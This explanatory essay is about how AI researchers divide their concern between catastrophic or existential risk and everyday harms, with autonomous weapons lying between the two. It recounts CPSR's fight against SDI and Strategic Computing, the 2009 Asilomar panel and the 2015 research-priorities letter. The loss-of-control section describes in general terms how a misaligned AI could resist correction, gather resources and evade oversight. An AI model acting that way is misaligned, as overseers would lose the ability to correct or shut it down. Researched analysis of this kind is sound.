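# AI researchers' concerns about catastrophe and about everyday harm, and where autonomous weapons fall between them

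## The two kinds of concern and why autonomous weapons belong to both

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which of its dangers deserve the most attention. Some study the harm that AI systems already do through discrimination, surveillance, bad advice and lost work. Others fear events that could kill very many people or end human control over the future. Many researchers have both concerns. Autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without further human involvement, raise both because armed forces reportedly use some already and some researchers think they could lead to catastrophe.

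A researcher can have all of these worries at once. She may suspect that a company's software for sorting job applications, built with methods she teaches, marks women down. She may fear that an armed drone that finds its own targets will kill the wrong people. And she may think that some laboratory will probably build an AI system more capable than any person within her lifetime and lose control of it.

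The hiring software is a case of everyday harm, which deployed AI systems do to people in ordinary life. The drone is an autonomous weapon if, once activated, it selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Bode, Huelss and colleagues (2023), who study the governance of such weapons, use a similar definition and add that armed forces reportedly use more and more systems that could meet it, such as loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to strike. Software that only proposes targets to an officer falls outside the definition, though the distinction is less clear when the officer has little time to check them. Founders Pledge, a charity with a fund for reducing global catastrophic risks, is concerned about AI-assisted targeting in Gaza because of how quickly it let the Israeli military find and strike targets.

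A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a very large scale, such as mass death. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. They differ in whether people could recover. A war that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a catastrophe, but the survivors could rebuild. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people could lose their say over the future gradually and permanently, without any sudden disaster.

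Writers on AI often blur these terms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds that both critics and proponents do this. The paper favours reserving "existential risk" mainly for extinction, a narrower usage than that of the philosopher Toby Ord, who also includes a permanent collapse of civilisation and a dystopia with no way out. The popular word "doom" is also ambiguous. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that some people use it to mean literal extinction and others a loss of control over society. In AI ethics, "existential" can even refer to a threat to one person or community, so two people may argue about existential risk while meaning different things.

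The AI safety research community studies mainly advanced AI that is misaligned (pursuing goals its developers or users did not intend), misused or beyond control. The AI ethics community studies mainly fairness, accountability, transparency and the social effects of deployed systems. In *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (2024), the mathematician Olle Häggström, who places himself mostly on the safety side, calls the difference mostly one of emphasis. The two communities also diagnose failures differently. According to Roytburg and Miller's *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025), safety researchers tend to trace a failure to a badly specified objective, and ethics researchers to social arrangements that software reproduces and enlarges. About the hiring tool, a safety researcher might ask what the developers trained it to maximise,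 while an ethics researcher might ask whose past decisions the training data records and how a rejected applicant can appeal.

Neither label is quite fair. Concern for people in the distant future is an ethical position, and a biased policing system is a safety issue for the people the police stop. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) still uses both labels, but only "for the sake of convenience".

### Loss of control and autonomous weapons

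Most researchers who fear extinction from AI fear loss of control over advanced AI more than armed robots. Swoboda and colleagues find two routes to extinction in the literature. The first is accidents and misuse, especially the use of AI to make biological or chemical weapons. The second, which is more prominent, is AI systems pursuing their own goals against human interests.

The argument for that second danger is roughly that developers find it hard to state exactly what they want, so a system may end up with a goal slightly different from the one they meant. A system can reach almost any goal more easily if it keeps running, gathers resources and keeps that goal unchanged, so a capable system has reason to resist correction. If it can also improve its own abilities, it may come to outmatch the people who try to switch it off. Every step is open to dispute. Most versions of the argument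 assume artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, or something more capable still.

Losing control of AI would not necessarily lead to extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the definition in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, in which general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition of the report compares the milder cases to computer viruses, which have long spread almost irreversibly without bringing down the internet. It also notes that AI could cause a catastrophe while still under human control.

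An autonomous weapon such as a loitering munition can kill a family in a car that resembles a military vehicle without having general intelligence or disobeying anyone. People who connect such weapons with global catastrophe usually have war between humans in mind. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists loss of control, misuse and war between great powers as separate risks. According to MIT Sloan's summary of a survey of 272 specialists, experts gave deploying autonomous weapons, hacking and designing bioweapons as examples of deliberate misuse.

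*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) names three dangers of weapons that use AI for targeting or battlefield decisions: poor reliability in unfamiliar surroundings, weaker human oversight and unanticipated escalation. Poor reliability can kill civilians in any war where armies use these weapons. Escalation could turn a local mistake into a much larger conflict if one side's machines respond to the other's before commanders can intervene. How far such escalation could go is disputed, and the claim that it could be existential would also require an explanation of why survivors could not recover.

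Some researchers would not separate everyday harms from catastrophic ones. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, one respondent called it a misconception that catastrophic risk stems from rogue AI. The respondent blamed slow harms that accumulate: fake news, growing inequality, and autonomous weapons that make military confrontation more frequent. This is one person's answer to an open question, but in it everyday harms and autonomous weapons are both causes of catastrophe.

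### Why "near-term" and "long-term" describe the concerns badly

Many writers call everyday harms "near-term" and existential risks "long-term". *Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) showed that these terms mix several distinctions, sometimes within one author's definitions. For instance, a 2017 careers guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage defined near-term issues by timing, as those that society is "grappling with today", but long-term issues by capability, as those that arise only, or much more, when AI is far more advanced.

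The confusion has led people to misunderstand each other's arguments. In 2016 the AI researcher Oren Etzioni attacked the philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) that AI could cause human extinction, citing survey data that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone interpret the exchange as actually a disagreement between Etzioni and Bostrom about whether work on the problem today is important and likely to achieve anything.

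"Long-term" has become an even worse label as forecasts have shortened. Häggström recalls that the most ambitious forecast of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, but by 2024 estimates were often under ten years. He proposed dropping the term. By September 2026, Axios was reporting that AI researchers had publicly warned about extinction within the next decade. "Near-term" has the opposite fault, because discrimination will continue beyond the near term. The word can also make people who work on discrimination sound short-sighted.

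Prunkl and Whittlestone replace the pair with four dimensions: impacts (how soon the effects on society come), capabilities (how advanced the AI is), certainty (how well people understand the problem) and extremity (how large the harm could be). Each is a spectrum. Five cases, with rough placements that a specialist could well contest, look like this:

| Case | When the harm comes | Capability it requires | Certainty | Possible scale |
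|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool that marks women down | Now | Existing systems | High, because auditors can measure it | Many individuals, one decision at a time |
| Bias and job loss that harden into lasting inequality | Begins now, builds over decades | Existing systems | Moderate to low | Whole societies |
| An autonomous weapon | Now for mistaken strikes, unknown for a wider war | Existing systems | High for deaths in combat, low for global escalation | From one person to mass death |
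| A pathogen that someone designs with AI's help | Possibly within years | Existing or somewhat better systems | Low to moderate | Up to mass death, perhaps more |
| An AI system that escapes control | Disputed, from a few years to never | Better long-term planning and evasion of oversight than current systems have | Disputed | Up to extinction |

Only the hiring tool and the escaped AI fit the two old labels. The inequality case combines existing technology with distant effects, and Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would neglect such combinations. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’* describes one such case, in which biased algorithms, technological unemployment and the growing power of technology companies together lock in far more extreme global inequality.

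Autonomous weapons are harder to place because they span a range in three of the four columns. Prunkl and Whittlestone mention the ethics of autonomous weapons among issues that people call "near-term". That label covers a drone killing a soldier or civilian this year, but it leaves out a possible world war.

More extreme harms are usually more speculative, so researchers who insist on well-understood problems tend to find smaller ones. This tension may drive much of the disagreement. Differences in values also contribute, since one researcher may feel a special duty to people alive today, or to the worst off among them, while another gives future generations equal weight. The disagreement also depends on beliefs about how fast AI will advance and whether anyone can usefully prepare for systems that do not yet exist.

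### Two factions, or a caricature of them

Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, gave an influential early description of the quarrel in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He called the two sides presentists and futurists. Presentists think attention should go to existing and near-term AI, while futurists think it should go to the potential for radically transformative AI.

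Baum traced futurism to pioneers such as I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined machines that improve themselves until they far surpass human intelligence. When early predictions of human-level AI failed, most researchers turned to narrow, practical systems and grew wary of grand claims, partly to protect their scientific reputations. In his account, some modern futurists want to build general intelligence, while others are ethically concerned about future people and focus on AI because it might affect so many of them. Opposition to racial bias rests on the principle that all lives count equally. Baum found it ironic that extending this principle to people not yet born can lead a futurist to set racial bias aside in favour of whatever might decide the fate of later generations.

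Baum proposed dividing the field instead into "societalists", who would develop AI for its effects on society, and "intellectualists", who would develop it for its own sake. Presentists and futurists who cared about society would then be on the same side. Together they could promote professional norms of social responsibility, do technical work that makes any AI system safer, and build up expertise in government. The argument about norms is the most interesting. Researchers who learn to care about the effects of today's systems may still care when advanced AI arrives, though nobody can yet know whether they will. The proposal also does little for a funder with money for only one project. Baum based his descriptions of the two factions on reading, observation and conversation with both, so they show what each side argues but not how many people agree with it. He acknowledged that some experts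 accept both claims.

Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2019), in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, went further and called the perceived disconnect between the two kinds of concern a mistake. They argued that policies, research directions and collaborations built around present problems could shape the far future, so people who care about the far future should pay attention to the present. People working on present problems could in turn use the other group's forecasting and contingency planning.

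*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) makes the fullest argument against the picture of two camps, which it calls a false binary. According to the stereotypes, the "ethics" camp cares about social harm, sees its roots in society and dismisses talk of powerful AI as hype, while the "alignment" camp cares about extinction, sees a technical problem and believes the hype. The paper points out that people combine views on the pace of progress, corporate power and open-source models in ways that match neither stereotype, and that security professionals, regulators, start-up investors and enthusiasts for faster development have positions of their own. It adds that both supposed camps do not trust technology companies to police themselves, want regulation, and fear that design flaws will become hard to reverse.

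Bristow and colleagues acknowledge that the two sides disagree, and suggest this is partly because they differ on how likely AI is to become uncontrollable. They also find differences in moral outlook. Extinction research tends to favour the greatest good for the greatest number, while ethics research tends to prioritise those who bear the heaviest burdens. Their evidence, which consists largely of published arguments, open letters and social media posts, shows that many positions fit neither stereotype, but it cannot establish what share of researchers hold them.

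Talk of a "divide" also tends to conflate three claims that call for different evidence: that individual researchers have different concerns, that their communities are separate, and that this separation is a fault. An investigator can check the first by asking researchers and the second by looking at who writes papers with whom. Both can hold to different degrees. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed inside a community, yet judging by keywords, 51% of authors with two or more papers had work touching both fields. Separation is also not always a fault. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) recommend that the fields share research problems, but think it may be worth keeping the communities apart so that each can follow its own line of inquiry.

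The remaining claim is that the two concerns compete for money, attention or regulation, so that a gain for one is a loss for the other. The distraction argument, that talk of extinction draws resources away from everyday harms, depends on this claim. Häggström points out that the concerns do compete if the total pool of resources is fixed, but that alarm about one danger could also enlarge the pool for both. The fact that researchers form separate communities or have different priorities doesn't show which of these happens.

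The two groups' interests may coincide on some policies. *Bridging the Gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) borrows from constitutional law the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. It cites the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as an example. Limits on autonomous weapons are an obvious candidate for another such agreement, because a lawyer who wants to protect civilians and a researcher who fears an accidental war between nuclear powers could support the same treaty.

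## Computer scientists against military AI in the 1980s

Computer scientists objected to autonomous weapons long before the campaign for a treaty on them. In October 1981 researchers at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center in California started an electronic mailing list for colleagues who feared nuclear war. People from Stanford University joined, and in the summer of 1982 the group named itself Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR). Its co-founder Severo Ornstein had earlier worked on SAGE, a computerised air defence system that the US military paid for. Finn and DuPont (2020) reconstruct the group's first decade from archives and interviews with seven of its leading figures in *From closed world discourse to digital utopianism*.

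CPSR's founders believed that a computer failure or a human mistake "could accidentally trigger a nuclear war", but they were less sure how to argue the point. Lucy Suchman, who co-directed the Palo Alto chapter, led discussions on whether to call the militarisation of computing wrong or only to say that the machines would not work. Brian Cantwell Smith, the first president, wanted technical arguments, and his view prevailed in public. These arguments gave CPSR an authority that other peace groups lacked, because its members built computers for a living. But they also left the group with less to say about machines that worked perfectly and still did harm.

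### Strategic Computing and "Star Wars"

In October 1983 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research agency, announced a plan that became one of CPSR's main targets. *Strategic Computing* (1983) proposed a new generation of "machine intelligence technology" for defence, with a five-year budget of $600 million and three showpiece applications, one for each armed service. The Army would get an autonomous land vehicle that could sense its surroundings and plan its own movements. The Air Force would get a "pilot's associate" to help aircrew overloaded with information. The Navy would get a battle management system that would forecast events, suggest courses of action and explain its reasons. DARPA also asked readers to imagine fully autonomous vehicles on attack missions.

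Ornstein, Smith and Suchman replied to DARPA on behalf of CPSR in an assessment reprinted in Computers and People (1985). DARPA had argued for automation because war had become too fast and unpredictable for people alone. Ornstein, Smith and Suchman thought unpredictability was a reason to keep computers out of decisions in battle. Any computer system, with or without AI, can respond appropriately only to a limited range of situations, and they expected battle to produce situations outside that range.

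Some members said more bluntly that DARPA was building "killer robots". According to *Strategic Computing*, Roland and Shiman's (2002) history of the programme, these critics expected the land vehicle, nominally for reconnaissance, to become a robot tank. They asked who would write its rules of engagement and whether it could recognise women and children in its path, concerns that didn't depend on nuclear war.

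The other target was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars". In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete". Planners imagined layers of sensors and weapons, many of them in orbit, that would attack missiles at each stage of flight. The system would have to act quickly, because a missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, its warheads then coast for 20 to 30 minutes, and the last chance to stop them may last 40 seconds. *Computing, research, and war*, an article on teaching students about military computing, described the aim as a system that finds and destroys targets more or less in real time, without human intervention. Such a system would be an autonomous weapon, though one aimed at missiles.

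In the Senate, Paul Tsongas and Joseph Biden pressed DARPA's director, Robert Cooper, on whether a president could make an informed decision before the weapons had to fire. Cooper dismissed the question as hypothetical. Roland and Shiman report that he privately doubted SDI could work but was defending the administration's policy.

### Parnas's argument about software

In May 1985 the SDI office asked David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, to join a panel on the computing that the missile defence would need. The nine-member panel paid $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). Parnas resigned on 28 June, the first scientist hired by the SDI office known to do so. The Pentagon could not easily dismiss him as a pacifist, because he had spent more than eight years working on software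 for military aircraft and had never before objected to defence research.

He set out his reasons in eight short essays, published together as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985). They start from a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. Continuous functions describe much of what traditional engineers build, so a small change in input produces a small change in output. But software has far too many distinct states to test, and a slight change in circumstances can put it in a state its programmers never considered. Programmers therefore work by trial and error, and companies release a program when the discovery of new errors has slowed to a rate that managers can accept.

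This works tolerably if people can use the program, see it fail and repair it. Parnas recalled that the military flew programmers to Navy ships by helicopter, and that trucks carrying computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls. But nobody could test a missile defence under realistic conditions before the war it was built for, and that war would be too short for repairs and would leave little chance for human intervention. The designers would also have to make assumptions about enemy missiles and decoys, which the enemy could change when it attacked. And they could not know which of their own sensors, weapons and communication links would survive the start of the attack.

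Parnas also considered whether AI or mathematical proofs could make the software reliable. Much AI of the time consisted of rules of thumb that programmers collected from human experts and wrote into code. He trusted such programs even less than ordinary ones, because programmers added a rule whenever they met a case the old rules missed, which made the programs' behaviour hard to predict. He also doubted that programmers could find experts to copy who could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight. Mathematical proofs of correctness did not help much either, because the ones he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines, and a proof shows only that a program matches its specification, which may itself be wrong. He wrote that he could not build the system even with all the resources he wanted, and he did not expect 20 years of research to change that.

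If Parnas was right, the United States could never rely on the shield. CPSR had started with a different claim, that a computer fault could begin a war. To argue that faulty software could cause an accidental war, one also has to show that a person or machine would act on a false warning.

### Borning on false alarms

Alan Borning, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who worked with CPSR, collected the evidence on that question. The incidents in Borning (1987), in *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, had quite different causes:

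| Date | What the warning system showed | Cause | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 October 1960 | A massive Soviet attack, with 99.9% certainty | A radar in Greenland had picked up the rising moon | Not given |
| 9 November 1979 | A missile attack | A test tape of a simulated attack ran on a computer that human error had connected to the live system | Six-minute alert; ten fighter aircraft took off |
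| 3 June 1980 | Submarine-launched missiles, then land-based ones | A faulty chip | About 100 bomber crews received orders to start their engines; cancelled after 3 minutes 12 seconds |
| 6 June 1980 | Land-based missiles | The same chip | Bomber crews started their engines again |

The chip failure shows how small the fault can be. A communications computer constantly sent filler messages to check that its lines worked. These had the same form as a real attack warning, with a zero for the number of missiles, and the designers had included none of the standard error checks. When the chip failed, random digits replaced the zeros. The moon incident involved a kind of error Borning considered more insidious, a mistake in the specification. The equipment did what its designers had asked, but nobody had accounted for the moon.

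Accounts differ on how close these alarms came to causing war. In 1979 someone woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, who was about to telephone President Carter when the alarm proved false, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*. Kimball (2019), in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe*, calls it one of the most dangerous false alarms of the nuclear age. Borning, however, thought the United States had been nowhere near launching its missiles, because the procedures gave officers time to notice that something was wrong and required confirmation from independent sensors. In June 1980 the officers saw that command posts were receiving different information and that the supposed attack followed no logical pattern.

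The false alarms are therefore better evidence for keeping people in the decision than for the view that computers had nearly destroyed the world. Borning feared that the same people would do worse in a crisis. During the Suez crisis of 1956, American commanders received four alarming reports in one night, including one of unidentified jets over Turkey. The jets were a flock of swans, and the other reports were also mistaken or had innocent explanations, but together they looked like the start of a Soviet operation. Borning also worried that each side's alert could set off the other's, an early version of today's arguments about escalation between automated forces.

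The other problem was how little time there was to respond to a warning. A land-based missile took about 30 minutes to fly between the two countries, and American Pershing II missiles in Europe could reach Soviet targets in 12 minutes or less. These short flight times encouraged interest in "launch-on-warning", a policy of firing back before the enemy's warheads land. The physicist Richard Garwin proposed a system that would launch about 50 missiles on the evidence of satellites alone, without waiting for radar. He calculated that electrical noise had almost no chance of producing the launch code by accident. Borning accepted the calculation but thought it misleading because it left out everything else that might go wrong. Even if the missiles flew unarmed until a further command, as Garwin suggested, Soviet officers would still see 50 missiles coming.

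### What the defenders said

John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research, thought the critics were speaking "beyond their competence" to help a political cause. In a letter of 31 July 1985, he wrote that an official study had estimated the SDI program at 6 to 10 million instructions, while the telephone company AT&T already ran a program of 50 million lines with about three times as many interconnections, which had worked as soon as engineers switched it on (McCarthy, 1985). He also wrote that programmers could prove parts of the SDI software correct and test the rest in simulated battles harsher than a real one.

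AT&T's program shows that size alone is no obstacle, but callers are not trying to defeat the telephone network, and engineers can repair it after it fails. Even a harsh simulated battle can leave out the decoy that the enemy actually uses.

Parnas's former colleagues on the panel gave a more careful answer in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985* (1985), which concluded that the necessary software was feasible with technology that could exist within several years. The panel thought it was a mistake to design the weapons first and write the software to control them afterwards. It preferred a network of loosely coordinated parts, so that engineers could test a few of them and infer how the whole would behave. This answers the objection about testing, but only if the parts seldom depend on one another.

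The panel still called battle management and communications the "paramount" problem of strategic defence. It did not expect early versions of the defence to be close to perfect, but thought they would be useful if they stopped enough warheads to make Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed. Parnas was judging the software by Reagan's promise to make nuclear weapons obsolete, while the panel was partly defending a more modest goal. Both could be right, because software with serious faults might complicate an attack, but no government could give up its own deterrent because of it.

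Supporters of Strategic Computing had another reason to be relaxed about the weapons. According to Finn and DuPont, DARPA's managers had included the military applications to satisfy generals and justify the programme to Congress, and many researchers saw it mainly as a chance to transform their field. But Frederick Brooks and Robert Everett, two eminent computer engineers on a Pentagon advisory panel, shared CPSR's doubts that AI was ready for what DARPA had promised.

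### What became of the programmes

CPSR stopped neither programme. Roland and Shiman write that its opposition even raised Strategic Computing's standing in the Pentagon. Salisbury (2020) recounts in *A Cautionary Tale on Ambitious Feats of AI* that DARPA spent more than $1 billion on Strategic Computing between 1983 and 1993, but the programme's aim of general machine intelligence had vanished by 1990. Budget cuts were partly to blame, and so was the technology, since a vision system built for one setting would not work in another. Work on speech recognition and language did better and found military and commercial uses. The failures support the critics' doubts about the AI of the 1980s but are much weaker evidence about later systems.

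SDI cost $22 billion over eight years, and the government never built the shield that Reagan described. Work on missile defence continued under other plans, and Wordyard (2007) noted that the Pentagon and its contractors were "still at it". Nobody ran the software that Parnas said could not be trusted, so his prediction was never tested directly.

### From missiles to databases and offices

CPSR's members had meanwhile taken up other concerns. As early as 1983 one complained in the newsletter of a drift away from "the nuclear issue". A workplace group campaigned for safer conditions, gender equality and privacy for employees. CPSR also hosted the first American conference on participatory design, a practice from the Scandinavian labour movement in which people whom designers usually ignore help design the systems they will use. The work on civil liberties began almost by accident. Gary Chapman,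 the executive director, recalled that he and Ornstein wanted more variety in the newsletter and kept receiving good articles on the subject.

One campaign linked the older concern about catastrophe to the newer one about everyday harm. The FBI wanted to upgrade its central crime database, the National Crime Information Center, and use it to track people's movements, even if they had not been charged with a crime. CPSR objected that this would invade privacy and that the database was unreliable and could wrongly flag innocent people. The FBI dropped the tracking proposal after CPSR's 1988 report. A false match in a police database is much the same error as a false missile warning, and both are dangerous because officials treat the computer's output as authoritative.

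Some of CPSR's predecessors had opposed both war and surveillance. Computer People for Peace, an anti-war group to which the Stanford computer scientist Terry Winograd had belonged, joined a lawsuit against surveillance by the New York police in 1971, according to The Outline. But several of CPSR's founders came to see these as two separate problems, and the need for funding intensified the argument. Membership had peaked at 3,100 in 1988–89 and fell to 2,100 by 1991. In 1990 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a new group devoted to freedom online, gave CPSR $275,000 for work on civil liberties. This was the largest donation CPSR had ever received and probably saved the organisation, but the next newsletter barely mentioned the old subjects.

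Before a CPSR leadership retreat in February 1991, Winograd complained that lawyers were doing most of the civil liberties work and that his own expertise had little relevance to their legal and social arguments. Ornstein agreed. Jeff Johnson, a board member, wanted to revive the programme on reliability and risk because he did not believe that the end of the Cold War had made military computers safe. Winograd suggested splitting CPSR in two.

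None of them argued that privacy was unimportant. A kind of expertise had held the early CPSR together, and the idea of unreliable machines with too much authority fitted that expertise well. That idea covered missile warnings, robot tanks and the FBI's database, but not an employer who monitors staff with software that works as intended, or a police force that tracks the right person without good cause. To object to those cases, CPSR needed to argue that some uses of computers are wrong even when the computers work, an argument its founders had mostly kept out of public view in 1982.

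The dispute also bears on whether concerns about catastrophe and everyday harm compete. The donation was new money, so it took nothing from the weapons work, but it did shift the newsletter and the staff towards the subject it funded. The Cold War was ending at the same time, so the weapons work would probably have shrunk anyway. In 1994 CPSR helped to launch a separate body for privacy, the Electronic Privacy Information Center. CPSR itself lasted until 2013. The Public Sphere Project's closure notice, *CPSR Dissolution and Gary Chapman, Winner of CPSR's Norbert Wiener Award*, described CPSR as a "big tent" and added that cheap drones had kept its original concern relevant.

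## The 2009 Asilomar panel and the research priorities letter of January 2015

In 2008 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, began a study of where AI might lead. AAAI's president, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research, ran the study with Bart Selman of Cornell University. AAAI lists 25 panel members, including the machine learning researchers Tom Mitchell and Andrew Ng, the roboticist Sebastian Thrun and the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden. AAAI asked them to respond to fears that people might lose control of intelligent machines, and to consider the economic, legal and ethical effects of AI.

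After months of emails and calls, 19 of the panel's members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists had discussed the dangers of genetic engineering in 1975. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) played down the parallel, noting that the biologists had met during a moratorium because their field was moving so fast, whereas AI researchers openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing.

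### What the three subgroups concluded

David McAllester, a machine learning researcher, chaired the subgroup on long-term outcomes and control. The subgroup reviewed earlier writing on an "intelligence explosion", in which computers design computers more intelligent than themselves. Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about such an explosion and large-scale loss of control. The panel still wanted research on how to understand and verify what complex systems might do. Some members also wanted a clearer definition of an intelligence explosion so that researchers could study how likely it was.

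The subgroup also proposed reassuring people outside the field by telling them that radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and turning attention to "actionable, shorter-term challenges". It thought the public, science fiction writers and futurists dwelt on extreme outcomes and overlooked the problems of deploying real applications. This is an early form of the distraction argument, although the panel did not claim that fear of catastrophe was taking money from other work.

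Milind Tambe of the University of Southern California chaired the subgroup on nearer-term disruption. It wanted AI methods that protect people's privacy, and machines that can explain their reasoning and hand control smoothly back to a person. It also warned that criminals or hostile governments might build malicious software that studies a person for a long time and then secretly acts against them. The panel knew of no such attack but wanted research on defences to start before one happened. People who feared losing control of AI also argued that research should start before the harm occurred.

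The third subgroup, under David Waltz of Columbia University, dealt with ethics and law. It considered systems that might one day make or advise on high-stakes decisions, such as medical treatment or the targeting of weapons, and asked who would be liable if they caused harm that nobody had foreseen. It also discussed machines that imitate emotions they do not have. The subgroup treated weapons as a problem of responsibility, and the interim report does not discuss whether they could start or widen a war. According to The New York Times' *Scientists Worry Machines May Outsmart Man* (2009), participants in the panel agreed that robots able to kill autonomously already existed or soon would.

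The newspaper also reported a discussion of job losses, which the interim report leaves out. Neither account mentions software that discriminates. Mitchell told the newspaper that he had arrived thinking the famous predictions about superhuman machines were badly wrong. He left wanting to be more outspoken, particularly about everyday harm from the vast amounts of data that organisations collect on people's lives.

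### Confidence without published reasons

Critics soon noticed that the panel had proposed to share the reasons for its confidence but had not published them. The interim report summarises opinions but gives no argument against an intelligence explosion. Horvitz and Selman's 2012 reprint of *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* still described the final report as not yet issued, and AAAI's page on the study has only the interim report, some slides and the newspaper article.

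The summary also hid disagreement. *The Singularity* (2009), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, recounts a conversation with McAllester, the chair of the sceptical subgroup. He thought an "AI chain reaction", in which a computer repeatedly builds a better version of itself, was certain to happen eventually and could happen within a couple of decades. The interim report does not record how many members agreed with him, so the report is weak evidence even of what the 25 members believed.

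The report comes closest to giving a reason for the panel's outlook when it remarks on slow progress. In a reply printed with the 2012 version, Itamar Arel, who worked on machine learning, attributed that outlook to frustration at the lack of a breakthrough and warned that one might come soon. He mentioned deep learning, which trains many-layered networks loosely modelled on the brain, as a promising line of work.

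Horvitz proposed a much longer study to take up the questions the panel had left unfinished. In his memo *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*, Horvitz (2014) explained that the panel had raised too many issues for a single setting. He approached Stanford University early in 2014, and it accepted his proposal that June. The study's standing committee appoints a new panel every five years. His list of topics included privacy, the economy, democracy, crime, warfare and loss of control. He still expected delays in adopting useful AI, in hospitals for example, to do more damage than the things people feared. He wrote that anxieties about loss of control "need to be addressed even if they are unwarranted". This position leaves the matter more open than the panel's plan to reassure people did.

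### What had changed by 2015

In *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years after the panel, Selman recalled that most members in 2009 had seen a need for careful study but no great urgency. The warnings came from outside the field, and researchers found them alarmist. Since then, "a good fraction" of AI researchers had changed their minds because progress seemed to be accelerating.

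His main explanation was that machines had begun to see and hear. Researchers had spent decades on methods for reasoning and planning that assumed someone would supply a description of the world, which robots could not produce for themselves. Researchers could now connect those methods to working perception. Part of the reason was deep learning, whose core ideas dated from the mid-1980s but had needed far more computing power and data. Many researchers had given up on it. Large companies were also investing more in the field than ever before.

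Selman's account explains why researchers expected faster progress, but it doesn't show that a more capable machine would escape control. He also listed things that machines still could not do. A person who reads that a large ball crashed through a table "because it was made of Styrofoam" knows that "it" means the table, but a computer of the time often did not. He found no consensus about what to do. He thought researchers might agree to ban autonomous lethal drones, but that restricting the technologies behind them, such as face recognition, would be much harder. He preferred to build safeguards into AI systems, such as a separate program that monitors the main one.

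A researcher quoted in *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, a survey of researchers' statements, noticed the same shift, having found that senior colleagues were privately taking the issue very seriously but had not said so in public. The roboticist Rodney Brooks was not persuaded. He thought the worry rested on a "fundamental error", because people mistook real advances in one aspect of AI for progress towards a machine with feelings and a will of its own. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, replied in *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines* (2015). MIRI anticipated Dafoe and Russell's reply to Etzioni by pointing out that Bostrom's institute at Oxford looked ahead over centuries.

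### The letter and its two lists

The Future of Life Institute, a volunteer-run group that aims to reduce existential risks, held a conference on AI in Puerto Rico from 2 to 4 January 2015, according to the campaign group Stop Killer Robots. By 11 January, more than 70 people had signed the open letter that followed, according to *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER). More than 8,000 had signed by the end of the year.

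The Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), called for more research to make AI "robust and beneficial". It did not mention extinction, unemployment or weapons, so it was easy to sign. The signatories included Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who both feared superhuman AI, and Etzioni, who attacked Bostrom's argument the following year. At least eight members of the 2009 panel signed, including both chairs. We can therefore tell very little from a signature about which danger the signer had in mind.

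The details were in an attached document, later published as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016). Its short-term half starts with economics: which jobs machines will take over and when, how this will affect wages and inequality, and whether policies such as retraining or a basic income would help. It then turns to law and ethics. If driverless cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual road deaths in the United States, the makers might still face 20,000 lawsuits over the remaining deaths, so lawyers would have to work out who is liable. The document also covers privacy and the professional duties of computer scientists.

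Autonomous weapons also come under law and ethics. Russell and colleagues asked whether such weapons could comply with humanitarian law, whether anyone could define autonomy precisely enough to ban them, and how to keep a particular person responsible for each attack. They also asked whether the weapons might make governments more willing to fight or might cause "accidental" wars. This last question connects the weapons to catastrophe, and the 2009 panel had not raised it in its interim report.

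Discriminatory software, such as a biased hiring tool, is again missing from the document. Race and gender appear only in a remark that automation may widen income gaps along those lines.

The rest of the short-term half is computer science, under four headings that Russell and colleagues used again for the long-term half:

| Heading | Short-term example | Long-term example |
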